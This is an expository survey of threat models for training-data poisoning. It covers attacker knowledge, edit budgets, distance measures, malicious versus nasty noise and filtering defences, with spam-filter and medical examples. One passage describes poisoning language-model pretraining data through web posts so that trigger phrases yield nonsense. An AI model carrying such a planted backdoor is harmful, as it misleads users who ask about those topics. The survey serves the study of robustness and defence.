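# Threat models for data poisoning: what the attacker knows and how many training items it may change

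## What data poisoning is and what a threat model of it has to state

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning system's training data to change what the system learns. The attacker acts before training, which then runs as usual. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted software that generates signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. How much damage an attacker can do depends heavily on what one assumes about it, such as whether it can see the whole dataset or only guess at it, whether it may change ten records or half of them, and whether it wants to cause one particular mistake or make the system perform badly in general. A threat model states these assumptions explicitly, and researchers settle them before they test or prove anything.

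### A spam filter, and two ways to attack it

A spam filter's training data, for example, is a set of past emails. Each email has a label, "spam" or "ham" (legitimate mail), and features, the measurable facts the filter uses, which here are the words in the email. One email's features and label together make up one item. The learner is the procedure that turns the training data into a filter.

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time. Its learner mostly counts. For each word w it computes a raw score

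P(w) = s(w) / ( s(w) + h(w) )

where s(w) is the share of the spam emails in the training data that contain w, and h(w) is the same share for the ham emails. A score near 1 means that the word turns up mostly in spam. After some smoothing, the filter combines the scores of a new message's most telling words into one number between 0 and 1, and it labels the message spam if that number is above 0.9.

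Suppose an office has 100 spam and 100 ham emails on file, and the word "tender" occurs in one of the spam emails and ten of the ham. The shares are 0.01 for spam and 0.10 for ham, so the word's score is 0.01 / 0.11, or about 0.09. A rival bidder then sends the office 20 junk emails containing "tender", and the office correctly marks them as spam. At the next retraining, 21 of 120 spam emails contain the word, a share of 0.175, and its score rises to 0.175 / 0.275, or about 0.64. The filter is now more likely to treat a genuine invitation to tender as spam, even though nobody broke into a computer or mislabelled an email.

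Nelson and colleagues did this on a realistic scale. Their "dictionary attack" sends emails stuffed with ordinary vocabulary, in one version all 98,568 words of an English dictionary, so that legitimate mail in general starts to look like spam to the filter. With 101 such emails in a training set of 10,000 messages, most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter on. How one counts changes matters, because those emails made up 1% of the messages but a far larger share of the text. At 204 attack emails, the attacker's words outnumbered everyone else's by more than six to one.

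An attacker can also leave a filter's training alone and disguise the message, for instance by misspelling the words that give it away. NIST calls this evasion, and the disguised inputs are called adversarial examples. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) studies such inputs and assumes an adversary that may add a perturbation of limited size to an input but "cannot modify the training data, training procedure, or learned model parameters". By contrast, a poisoner can change training data but, in the simplest case, cannot control the inputs the model later receives.

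Poisoning changes the model for everyone, while an evasion attacker benefits only from the inputs it tampers with. In the tender example, the victim is an honest sender whose email the attacker never touched. Poisoning is also harder to reason about than evasion, because an edit affects predictions only after passing through the whole of training.

### Why "robust" means nothing by itself

A claim that a filter is robust to poisoning means little unless it specifies what the attacker may change. An attacker who may replace the entire training set can produce almost any filter that the learner is capable of producing, so the claim is false in that case. It is trivially true if the attacker may change nothing. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that without a threat model, proposed defences against adversarial examples are "often either not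 falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". They call for assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) use the same three categories in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* to sort more than 100 papers on poisoning.

Threat models for data poisoning can differ widely, as two recent examples show. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker might be a loan applicant who wants one application approved. The attacker can only flip labels in the training data and knows only that the lender will use some linear classifier. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the attacker posts material on the web, hoping that a language model will repeat it, without knowing which pages the developer's crawler will collect. A defence that works against the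 first attacker gives no reason to expect that it will work against the second.

The threat model's assumptions also affect the reported numbers. Gupta and colleagues report that relabelling just two images, out of thousands, can make a classifier read a handwritten 0 as a 4. Because their attacker does not know the victim's training procedure, they count an attack as successful if *some* linear classifier fits all the relabelled data and gives the answer the attacker wants. The victim's actual learner might not choose that classifier, so the two-label figure is only meaningful alongside this definition of success.

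A threat model also determines what would refute a claim. Jung and Szyller distinguish certified claims, which state that a prediction will not change under any permitted attack, from empirical claims, which report how a model performed against the attacks that were tried. One counterexample refutes a certified claim, while an empirical claim already allows for some failures. In both cases, the counterexample has to stay within the stated limits. If a filter's makers guarantee safety against 50 poisoned emails, an attack with 500 may be well worth publishing, but it does not refute their guarantee.

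### The definition of Ma, Zhu and Hsu

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) states all three parts of its threat model within a few lines. It covers learners that use randomness, which most earlier definitions had left out.

Their learner is a function of two things. It takes a dataset D and a vector of random numbers b, the noise, and returns a model, usually a list of parameters θ:

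θ = M(D, b), where b comes from a distribution ν.

All the randomness sits in b. Anyone who runs M twice on the same dataset with the same b gets the same model twice. One of the two kinds of learner that Ma and colleagues attack, output perturbation, trains in the ordinary way and then adds b to the finished parameters:

M(D, b) = b + argmin_θ { Σᵢ ℓ(θ, zᵢ) + λΩ(θ) }

Here ℓ(θ, zᵢ) is the loss, a measure of how badly the model θ does on item zᵢ, and λΩ(θ) is a penalty that keeps the parameters small. The other kind, objective perturbation, adds noise to the function being optimised instead of to the result, by including the term b·θ inside the braces.

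Nobody would spoil a good model with noise for no reason. The reason here is differential privacy, a standard meant to protect the people whose records make up a dataset. A learner is ε-differentially private if, for all datasets D and D̃ that differ by one item and every set S of possible models,

P( M(D, b) ∈ S ) ≤ e^ε · P( M(D̃, b) ∈ S ),

where the probability is over the draw of b. In plain words, altering one item can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1. (A looser version, written (ε, δ), adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side.) A limit on the influence of one person's record is also a limit on the influence of one poisoned record, and from this Ma and colleagues derive a bound on what an attacker can achieve with a given number of edits.

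With the learner in place, the threat model has three parts.

**Knowledge.** The attacker knows the full clean dataset D, the learner M and the noise distribution ν. It lacks only the noise realisation b that the victim's training run will use. Cinà and colleagues would add an entry for test data, since some attacks work only if the attacker knows in advance which inputs it wants the model to get wrong. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) explicitly lists this among the things its attacker knows. Ma and colleagues do not list it, but their attacker has this knowledge when it needs it, because those inputs appear in its cost function.

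**Ability.** The attacker may make up to k changes to the dataset, each of which can alter an item's features or label, add an item or delete one. The datasets it can produce form the edit ball B(D, k), centred on the clean dataset D with the budget k as its radius. What counts as one change is less obvious than it seems. The attacker can do nothing else. In particular, it cannot alter the training code, which NIST treats as a separate capability and illustrates with the random number generator. An attacker with access to the generator could choose b, so keeping b secret from it would be pointless.

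**Goal.** The attacker has a cost function C, which assigns a number to every possible model. The lower the number, the closer the model is to what the attacker wants. Since the attacker cannot know which model will come out, it minimises the average over the noise:

minimise J(D̃) = E_b[ C( M(D̃, b) ) ] over all D̃ in B(D, k).

J is the expected attack cost of a poisoned dataset, whereas C is the cost of a single trained model, and an attacker who confuses the two will choose the wrong dataset. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the victim was a private logistic regression with two parameters. The attacker could alter all 317 training items and wanted the parameters to be (2.6, 0). The dataset from which they had computed this target gives exactly these parameters without noise, but with noise its expected cost was 2.12. Their attack found another dataset that gives (2.21, 0.04) without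 noise and had an expected cost of 1.08 with it. Presumably noise changes the model less when it is trained on the second dataset.

### The order of moves

The definition is easiest to keep straight as a game with four steps.

1. The victim assembles the clean dataset D. The attacker sees it, along with M and ν.
2. The attacker chooses a poisoned dataset D̃ from B(D, k).
3. The victim's training run draws b from ν.
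4. The learner returns the model M(D̃, b), and the attacker incurs the cost C of that model.

The attacker acts once, before the draw, and cannot watch training and adjust. Swapping steps 2 and 3 gives a stronger attacker, which some researchers assume. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker that knows the model's starting parameters and the order in which training will go through the data. With those fixed, each poisoned dataset leads to exactly one model, so there is no need to average over b.

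Gupta and colleagues also describe their attack as a game in four steps, but theirs ends in a win or a loss. The game of Ma and colleagues can cover this case if C is 0 when the model gives the answer the attacker wants and 1 when it does not. J is then the probability that the attack fails.

### What the attacker is after

Ma and colleagues give three examples of cost functions. In a parameter-targeting attack, the attacker has a particular model θ′ in mind and wants the victim's model to land near it:

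C(θ̃) = ½ ‖θ̃ − θ′‖²

In a label-targeting attack, it has a list of m inputs, each with the label that it would like the model to give, and it wants the average loss on this evaluation set to be small:

C(θ̃) = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(θ̃, zᵢ*)

In a label-aversion attack, the evaluation set has the true labels and the attacker wants the loss to be large, which only takes a minus sign:

C(θ̃) = −(1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(θ̃, zᵢ*)

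The first two costs are never negative and the third is never positive. The sign matters because the bounds from differential privacy take one form for non-negative costs and another for non-positive costs.

Their experiments on real data used the label-targeting cost. One dataset has six measurements for each of 310 orthopaedic patients, and the task is to tell abnormal vertebrae from normal ones. The attacker chose a cluster of ten similar abnormal patients and tried to make the model classify them as normal. In another experiment, on 1,598 red wines, the attacker tried to make the model rate one of the worst wines as excellent. It reduced its cost effectively by altering 100 of the wines, about 6% of the data.

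A cost function only approximates what the attacker wants. Ma and colleagues call the attack on the patients successful because J fell below log 2, about 0.69, which is the loss of a model that gives even odds on every patient. The cost must be below that figure if the model misclassifies all ten patients, but the average can also be below it when a few of the ten still get the correct diagnosis. Label-aversion is similarly loose, since the logistic loss has no upper limit and a handful of wildly wrong predictions can outweigh many mild errors.

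Most of the literature sorts attackers' goals by which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong. Cinà and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attack. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, as the dictionary attack on SpamBayes does. A targeted attack causes errors on specific inputs that the attacker knows beforehand. Nelson and colleagues, who built the dictionary attack, also built a targeted attack that uses words the attacker expects to find in one particular email. With 300 attack emails and only 30% of the words guessed correctly, it changed the filter's classification of 60% of the target emails. A backdoor attack makes the model err on any input that contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and behave normally otherwise.

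The cost functions of Ma and colleagues can express all of these with a suitable evaluation set. Label-aversion on a representative sample of ordinary inputs gives the indiscriminate attack, and label-targeting on a single input gives at least part of the targeted one. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* defines success as changing one prediction while leaving all the others intact, but a cost computed on one input does not penalize changes to the others. An attacker who cares about stealth therefore has to add ordinary inputs with their correct labels to the evaluation set. For a backdoor attack, the evaluation set includes some inputs with the trigger and the attacker's label, and others without the trigger and with the correct label.

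Choosing the right cost function is usually not enough to describe a backdoor attack, because the trigger also has to be present when someone uses the model. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of test inputs as well as training data. The ability clause of Ma and colleagues covers only training data, so a threat model for backdoors needs an extra assumption about test inputs. Language models may be an exception. One aim that *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* considers is to make a model answer certain phrases with nonsense, so that people who ask about those topics learn nothing useful. Ordinary users type these trigger phrases themselves, so the attacker needs no access to the finished model.

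## Which changes count as an edit, and how edits are counted

Ma and colleagues let their attacker alter, add or delete up to k items, but they do not say which distance defines the edit ball B(D, k), and several are possible. If an attacker relabels an email in a spam filter's training data from "ham" to "spam", that could reasonably count as one change, or as two, because a ham email has been removed and a spam email with the same text added. A guarantee against ten changes would cover ten relabelled emails on the first count but only five on the second.

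### Five kinds of attacker

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) defines five classes of attacker. Each has a budget k and may put the final dataset in any order. To compare the classes, let r be the number of items in the clean dataset D that are missing from the poisoned dataset D̃, and let a be the number of items in D̃ that were not in D. Each copy of a repeated item counts separately.

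| Attacker | What it may do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing | Exchange up to k items for arbitrary others | r = a ≤ k |
| Label-flipping | Change the labels of up to k items | r = a ≤ k, and each new item has the features of the one it displaces |
| Adding | Add up to k arbitrary items | r = 0 and a ≤ k |
| Removing | Delete up to k items | a = 0 and r ≤ k |
| Adding-or-removing | Delete up to k items, then add up to k | r ≤ k and a ≤ k |

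The name of the adding-or-removing attacker is a little misleading, since it may do both and has a budget of k for each.

Every label-flipping attack is also a replacing attack, because a message with a new label is a new item. Every replacing attack is an adding-or-removing attack that leaves the size of the dataset unchanged. Adding-or-removing attacks also include everything that the adding attacker and the removing attacker can do. A replacing attacker can't exactly imitate either of those two, because it can't change the dataset's size.

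Gao and colleagues nevertheless call the replacing attacker "essentially as powerful" as the adding-or-removing one, and two of their main positive theorems hold for both. Suppose an attacker that can only replace items wants to delete three emails from a file of 10,000. It can overwrite them with copies of ordinary emails from elsewhere in the file. If it wants to add three emails, it can overwrite three ordinary ones. Either way, the learner receives almost the same data as it would from an attacker that can add and remove items. The difference between the attackers could matter in a small dataset with no ordinary items to spare, or for a contrived learner that behaves differently when the number of items is odd.

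The edit ball of Ma and colleagues is the same as the adding-or-removing class, apart from the reordering, as long as one change may alter both an item's features and its label. Suppose a poisoned dataset is missing r of the original items and the number of new items is a. The attacker can turn missing items into new ones, at one change each, until either the missing or the new items run out, and then delete or add the rest. This takes as many changes as the larger of r and a, so k changes are enough exactly when r ≤ k and a ≤ k.

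### Hamming distance and symmetric difference

The Hamming distance between two datasets of equal size n is the number of positions at which they differ:

H(D, D̃) = Σᵢ 1[zᵢ ≠ z̃ᵢ]

where the bracket is 1 if the i-th items differ and 0 if they are the same. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, use it to define their edit ball, which contains every dataset with H(D, D̃) ≤ ηn. The symmetric difference ignores positions. It is the number of items that are in one dataset and not in the other, which is r + a.

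In differential privacy, this choice determines when two datasets "differ by one item". *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) links the Hamming distance to "bounded" differential privacy, where the size of the dataset is public. A distance that counts insertions and deletions corresponds to "unbounded" differential privacy, where the size may be secret.

Papers do not use these names consistently. *Formal Privacy Guarantees with Invariant Statistics* (2024) uses both terms as above, but *The Laplace Mechanism has optimal utility for differential privacy over continuous queries* (2021) uses "Hamming distance" to mean the symmetric difference. Deleting one row then produces a Hamming distance of 1, although the usual Hamming distance is undefined for datasets of different sizes.

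Here is a small dataset on which to try these measures:

1. "Tender for road repairs", ham
2. "Minutes of Monday's meeting", ham
3. "Lunch on Friday?", ham
4. "Cheap watches", spam
5. "You have won a prize", spam

The attacker also has its own message, "Tender: cheap loans", labelled spam. The table shows four edits, and its fourth column counts changes as Ma and colleagues do.

| Edit | Hamming distance | Symmetric difference | Changes (alter, add or delete) | Classes that allow it when k = 1 |
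|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel message 1 as spam | 1 | 2 | 1 | Label-flipping, replacing, adding-or-removing |
| Delete message 5 | undefined | 1 | 1 | Removing, adding-or-removing |
| Add the attacker's message | undefined | 1 | 1 | Adding, adding-or-removing |
| Replace message 3 with the attacker's message | 1 | 2 | 1 | Replacing, adding-or-removing |

With a limit of 1 on the symmetric difference, the attacker could delete a message but could not relabel one, because relabelling counts as a deletion and an insertion, even though it may seem the milder change. Applying a guarantee stated in one of these units to an attacker measured in another requires converting by a factor of two.

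A replacement can be counted as two edits, a deletion and an addition, but it does not necessarily do twice the damage of a single deletion. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (2022) gives the most that one edit can change a sum of values between L and U. Adding or deleting a value changes the sum by at most the larger of |L| and |U|, while replacing a value changes it by at most U − L. If the values are ages from 18 to 100, a deletion can change the sum by up to 100, but a replacement by only up to 82. If the values range from −1 to 1, a replacement can change the sum by twice as much as a deletion.

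### In what sense the edit ball is a ball

One can write a dataset as a vector c(D) with an entry for every possible item, recording how many times that item occurs. The five messages give a vector with five 1s and zeros everywhere else. Relabelling message 1 lowers the entry for "Tender for road repairs, ham" from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for "Tender for road repairs, spam" from 0 to 1. The absolute changes add up to 2, the same as the symmetric difference, and this works for any two datasets:

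‖c(D̃) − c(D)‖₁ = Σ_z |c_z(D̃) − c_z(D)| = r + a

The expression on the left is the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. So the datasets within symmetric difference k of D form an l1 ball, restricted to vectors with nonnegative integer entries.

A Hamming ball is a ball in the metric-space sense. It contains everything within distance k of a centre, and the distance obeys the usual rules, such as the triangle inequality. Hamming distance does not come from a norm, however, because a norm must double when a vector is doubled. Changing a feature from 1 to 2 and changing it from 1 to 1,000 both count as one differing item. For many datasets, such as collections of emails, doubling an item is not even defined.

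If a dataset is represented as a vector of counts, the ball of Ma and colleagues, in which r and a are each at most k, is also a norm ball. Let v be the difference between the two count vectors. The larger of r and a is then ½(‖v‖₁ + |Σ_z v_z|), which is a norm. When the two datasets have the same size, the entries of v sum to zero and this norm is half the l1 norm. It also equals the smallest Hamming distance between the datasets over all reorderings, so the measures disagree much less when order is ignored.

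### Repeated items, reordering and people with many items

Both r and a count copies, because a learner that adds up a loss over all items gives each copy as much weight as any other item. Suppose an office has 30 copies of the same newsletter on file, all marked as ham, and an attacker relabels one of them as spam. If the dataset were treated as a plain set, in which an item is either present or absent, this edit would look like the addition of one spam message, since 29 ham copies remain. Adding a 31st ham copy would not count as a change at all. Against a different learner, one that deletes duplicates before training, an attacker gains no more from adding 100 identical emails than from adding one.

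The measures differ most when items are reordered. If message 5 moves to the front of the list, every position holds a different message, so the Hamming distance is 5, the largest value possible. The insert-delete distance, if it respects order, is 2, because the move takes one deletion and one insertion. The symmetric difference is 0. The documentation for OpenDP, a software library for differential privacy, includes a warning that its Hamming distance is sensitive to the order of the data.

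Gao and colleagues let all their attackers reorder the training data without using any of their budget, so even an attacker with a budget of zero can rearrange it. In Sosnin and colleagues' model, a poisoned item takes exactly the place in the training sequence that the original item had. Whether order matters depends on the learner. The learners that Ma and colleagues attack minimise a sum over all items, which is the same in any order. But rearranging the data can change the parameters of a neural network trained on small batches in a fixed sequence, so a guarantee for a fixed order does not cover an attacker who can reorder the data. If the victim shuffles the data thoroughly, with randomness that the attacker cannot see, rearranging it beforehand has no effect.

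The number of edited items is also a poor measure of the number of people involved. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* recommends these distances for tables in which each record holds one individual's data. For data in which one person has several records, OpenDP's *Supporting Elements* suggests that if each user can influence at most k records, changing one user's data changes the dataset by at most k in symmetric difference. This is correct when the user adds or withdraws records. A rival bidder who sends an office 20 junk emails makes 20 such edits. If the same person could rewrite 20 existing emails, the symmetric difference would be 40, because each rewrite removes one record and adds another.

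The number of items changed may also have little to do with the attacker's effort. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* that factories often buy their sensors from only a few suppliers. An attacker who finds a flaw in one device can compromise many others, and all the data they produce, with almost no extra effort.

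The meaning of a poisoning percentage also depends on what it is a percentage of, and on whether the attacker adds or replaces items. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017), 30% poisoned data means 300 poisoned items added to 1,000 clean ones. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues divide by the size of the final dataset, which would make the same attack 23%. If the attacker instead replaces 30% of a clean dataset of 1,000 items, the result is 300 poisoned items and 700 clean ones.

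### Whether the attacker chooses which items it changes

A budget of 1% can mean that the attacker chooses which items to change, or that the items are selected at random. *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (Valiant, 1985) introduced the random version, known as malicious noise. As each training item arrives, there is a probability η that the attacker may replace it with anything it likes. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li) gives this attacker unlimited computing power and a view of everything the learner has computed so far. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced a stronger attacker, which sees the whole dataset first and then replaces a fraction of the items, of its own choice, with arbitrary ones. The replacing attacker of Gao and colleagues is this "nasty" attacker with one known input as its target.

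Suppose a dataset of 1,000 emails contains only ten invitations to tender. A nasty attacker with a budget of ten can remove all of them, leaving the filter with no example of a genuine invitation. Under malicious noise with η = 1%, the attacker also gets about ten emails to rewrite, but each invitation has only a 1% chance of being among them, so the chance of losing all ten is 1 in 10²⁰. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (2017) describes the malicious attacker as one that can add corrupted items but cannot remove good ones. Some good items do disappear under malicious noise, but they are selected at random, so their loss only makes the clean part of the dataset slightly smaller.

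Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, found that whether this makes nasty noise much harder to learn from depends on what the learner may assume about its inputs. They consider only learners that run in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. Without that restriction, an exhaustive search for the rule that agrees with most of the data has an error proportional to η under either kind of noise.

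Blanc and colleagues prove that malicious and nasty noise are essentially equivalent when the learner has to work for any distribution of inputs, which for a filter means any mix of emails that an office might receive. If some efficient learner achieves an error rate of e under malicious noise at rate η, then some efficient learner achieves about e(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same rate. If η is 5% and e is 5.3%, the error rate under nasty noise is about 10%. The central step of the proof is that removing selected items amounts to changing the distribution of inputs, and the learner already has to work for every distribution.

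Malicious and nasty noise can differ greatly, however, when a learner needs to work for only one fixed distribution. For any number R, however large, there is a learning problem that an efficient learner can solve to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but on which no efficient learner can get even 51% of its predictions right under nasty noise at the rate η/R. This result holds if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography.

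The construction by Blanc and colleagues hides a secret key in the labels. Some inputs have labels that spell out the key, with many copies of each bit, and the labels of the other inputs look random to anyone without the key. A malicious attacker can add copies that contradict the correct ones but cannot delete the correct ones, so the learner receives both answers and can at least detect that the bit is unreliable. A nasty attacker can change the bit undetectably. The construction uses only keys whose encoded form contains few 1s, so a small budget is enough to turn all the 1s into 0s, after which every key looks the same.

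This problem is artificial, and the gap is far smaller for many ordinary learners. Blanc and colleagues define a class of learners that "ignore contradictory examples", meaning that their output stays the same if someone adds the same input twice, once with each label. Any such learner that tolerates malicious noise at rate η can be converted into one that tolerates nasty noise at nearly η/2. The factor of two arises because reversing a label takes one replacement but two additions. Suppose "Lunch on Friday?" appears once in the training data, labelled ham. An attacker who can replace items needs one edit, but an attacker who can only add them needs one spam copy to cancel the ham label and a second to leave a net spam label.

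The kind of edit also affects the lowest error rate that a learner can guarantee, however much data it has. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, settles the question for learners that may give random answers, such as a filter that labels a doubtful message as spam half the time. The best possible rates for learners with fixed answers were already known. With η at 10%, the formulas give these figures:

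| Edits the attacker may make | Fixed answers | Random answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance picks the items, the attacker rewrites them (malicious) | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| The attacker picks the items and replaces them (nasty) | 20% | 15% |
| The attacker picks the items and changes only their labels | 20% | 10% |

In general, the entries in the column for fixed answers are η/(1 − η), 2η and 2η, and those in the column for random answers are η/(2(1 − η)), 1.5η and η.

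An example explains the figures for fixed answers. Suppose one message makes up 20 of 100 emails. An attacker with ten edits relabels half of the copies, leaving ten marked spam and ten marked ham. The data would look the same whether the message was really spam or really ham. A filter that has to commit to one answer will be wrong in one of those two cases, and then it is wrong on 20% of all mail. The attacker only needs to change labels to do this, so being able to replace whole items does not raise the figure in that column. Under malicious noise, the attacker cannot choose which copies to relabel and has to match them with emails of its own. With ten emails against 90 clean ones, it can match a message that makes up at most a ninth of the clean mail, or 11.1%.

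A filter that answers at random on the disputed message is wrong half the time, which halves the error to 10% and 5.6%. Blanc proves that when an attacker can replace whole items, no learner that has to work for every distribution of inputs can guarantee an error below 15%. A learner that knows the true distribution can achieve 10%.

### Limits on what an edited item may contain

The attacker in the last row of that table may freely choose which items to edit but may change only their labels. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* points out that such an attacker cannot alter how often each kind of input occurs in the training data. Many threat models also restrict what an edited item may contain, as well as how many items may be edited.

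Sosnin and colleagues (2026) give two formal models that cover most of the usual restrictions. In their bounded model, the attacker picks at most k items. For each of them, the new features x̃ᵢ and the new label ỹᵢ have to stay close to the originals:

‖xᵢ − x̃ᵢ‖_∞ ≤ α and ‖yᵢ − ỹᵢ‖ ≤ β

The first norm is the largest change in any single feature. If the items are images with brightness values from 0 to 1 and α is 0.1, no pixel's brightness may change by more than 0.1. The attacker can change only labels if α = 0, and only features if β = 0. When the labels are categories such as spam and ham, β determines only whether the attacker may change them.

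In the arbitrary-substitution model, the attacker takes out a set S of at most k items and puts in a set S̃ of the same size:

D̃ = (D \ S) ∪ S̃, with |S| = |S̃| ≤ k

The new items need not resemble the old ones. Sosnin and colleagues require only that the new items' values lie in a fixed range, which keeps the optimisation problem behind their certificates bounded. The range can cover the whole input space if the inputs have natural limits, as physical measurements do.

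Neither model lets the attacker change the size or order of the dataset, so every poisoned dataset is within Hamming distance k of the clean one. The arbitrary-substitution model is the same as Gao and colleagues' replacing attacker, except that it does not allow reordering. A certificate under either model does not cover an attacker who adds items, which is the easiest attack on many systems. Steinhardt and colleagues consider only additions for this reason. Companies constantly collect new reviews, user feedback and insurance claims, but an attacker has to break into the system to modify stored records.

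Researchers use "clean-label" in two senses to describe attacks that do not rely on wrong labels. Sosnin and colleagues mean that the attacker leaves the label unchanged, while Hanneke and colleagues mean that the label is correct for the new item. Hanneke and colleagues also describe a 2021 model by Blum and others in which the attacker may add an unlimited number of items as long as every label is correct. The two senses usually agree for small changes to features, but they differ when an attacker replaces the text of a ham email with an advertisement for watches and keeps the label, which is now wrong. A ban on wrong labels can also restrict an attacker less than it seems to, as in the tender example, where the rival bidder's emails all had correct labels.

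Ma and colleagues' definition puts no limit on the contents of an edited item, but their experiments did. The attacker modified continuous features and, in regression tasks, labels, but never added or deleted items. After each step of the search for better poison, it also moved any value outside a bounded range back inside, because private learners usually assume bounded data and a value far outside the range would reveal the attack. The measured attacks are therefore weaker than the definition permits, and a different attacker with the same k might do more damage.

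The defender can impose limits too, by discarding suspicious items before training. Steinhardt and colleagues model this with a feasible set F, the set of items that the defender's filter lets through. The learner trains only on items in F, so an attacker has no reason to add anything outside it. They study two such filters for data with two classes. The "sphere" filter keeps an item if it is close enough to the centre μ_y of its class, and the "slab" filter measures closeness only along the line between the two centres:

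F_sphere = { (x, y) : ‖x − μ_y‖₂ ≤ R_y }

F_slab = { (x, y) : |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_(−y)⟩| ≤ s_y }

Here R_y and s_y are thresholds that the defender sets, and μ_(−y) is the centre of the other class.

How much F restricts the attacker varies greatly between datasets. Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender the true class centres, which no real defender would know. On images of handwritten 1s and 7s, none of the attacks they tried raised a linear classifier's error above 4%, even with 30% poisoned data, and they calculated an approximate upper limit of 7% for any attack. On film reviews, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. Reviews have many features, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, and this lets the attacker do harm while staying inside F.

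A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that may already contain poison. The attacker can then use some of its items to pull a centre towards the poison, so that the filter accepts items it would otherwise have rejected. With 30% poisoned data, this raised the error on the handwritten digits to 40%, above the 7% limit for fixed centres. Whether the filter accepts one poisoned item now depends on all the others, so the attacker no longer makes k separate choices from a fixed list of permitted items.

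All of these are hard limits, which an edited item either satisfies or breaks. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that real attackers weigh the risk of detection against the damage, and they make low detectability a second goal. This treats stealth as part of the attacker's goal rather than its abilities. It also weakens the intuition that a cautious attacker will change only a few items, because it may be more cautious to poison more items and change each one less.

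## What the attacker knows of the clean data

Ma and colleagues' attacker reads the whole clean dataset before choosing its edits, which most outsiders couldn't do. The rival bidder in the tender example knew roughly what an office's mail looks like but had never seen the archive. Researchers have proved that keeping the clean data secret can defeat an attack almost completely, and that a defender with enough extra data can do without secrecy. These results are compatible because they hold different things fixed.

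Attackers can be ranked by how much they know:

| Attacker | What it knows of the clean data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data-aware | Every item | A clerk with access to the whole mail archive |
| Partly informed | Some of the items | An employee who sees only one inbox |
| Data-oblivious | The distribution that the items come from | A rival firm that receives much the same kind of mail |
| Blind | At most a broad family of possible distributions | A stranger who knows only that the office receives mail in English |

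Each attacker in the table can do anything the attackers below it can, by ignoring its extra knowledge. Statisticians usually call the data-aware attacker "adaptive" and the data-oblivious one "oblivious".

### One game, with two steps swapped

Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, define the data-aware and data-oblivious attackers by a pair of games. The learner's task is feature selection, which means working out which of many measurements influence an outcome, such as which genes affect the severity of a disease. The attacker might be a drug company that wants an irrelevant gene to look important. The data-aware game goes as follows:

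1. The victim draws a clean dataset of n items from a distribution and shows it to the attacker.
2. The attacker, who also knows the distribution and the learner, makes up k poisoned items.
3. The learner runs once on the clean items alone and once on the clean and poisoned items together.
4. The attacker wins if the two runs select different features.

In the data-oblivious game, the attacker creates its poisoned items before the victim draws the dataset. The attacker still knows the distribution exactly, but not which items the victim will draw from it. Both games limit the size of the values in a poisoned item, because one item with enormous values could otherwise outweigh the whole dataset.

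Deng and colleagues classify attacks that plant items resembling one chosen target as data-oblivious, since these usually don't require seeing the training set. Attacks that optimise the poison against the training data, such as Ma and colleagues', are data-aware. Some attackers know part of the data, such as one who tampers with a data stream and has seen only the items that have already arrived.

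### Why it helps to see the sample

The learner in Deng and colleagues' main result is the Lasso, a standard method for feature selection. Let X be a table with one row of measurements per patient, and Y the list of outcomes. The Lasso picks the coefficients θ that minimise

(1/n) ‖Y − Xθ‖² + (2λ/n) ‖θ‖₁

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the outcomes. The second penalizes the size of the coefficients and sets a coefficient to exactly zero unless its feature improves the predictions enough. The Lasso selects the features whose coefficients are not zero.

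In a few hundred patients, some irrelevant genes, which have no real connection with the disease, will correlate with it by chance. If there are enough of these genes, one is likely to fall just short of being selected, and k poisoned items can then cause it to be selected. Deng and colleagues call such a feature unstable.

Suppose there are 500,000 irrelevant genes, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being unstable in a given sample. On average there will be five unstable genes, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. A data-aware attacker looks for an unstable gene and exploits it. A data-oblivious attacker must choose a gene without seeing the sample, so it picks an unstable one only about once in 100,000 attempts. It cannot target many genes at once, because the size of its items is limited and the effect on each gene would be too small.

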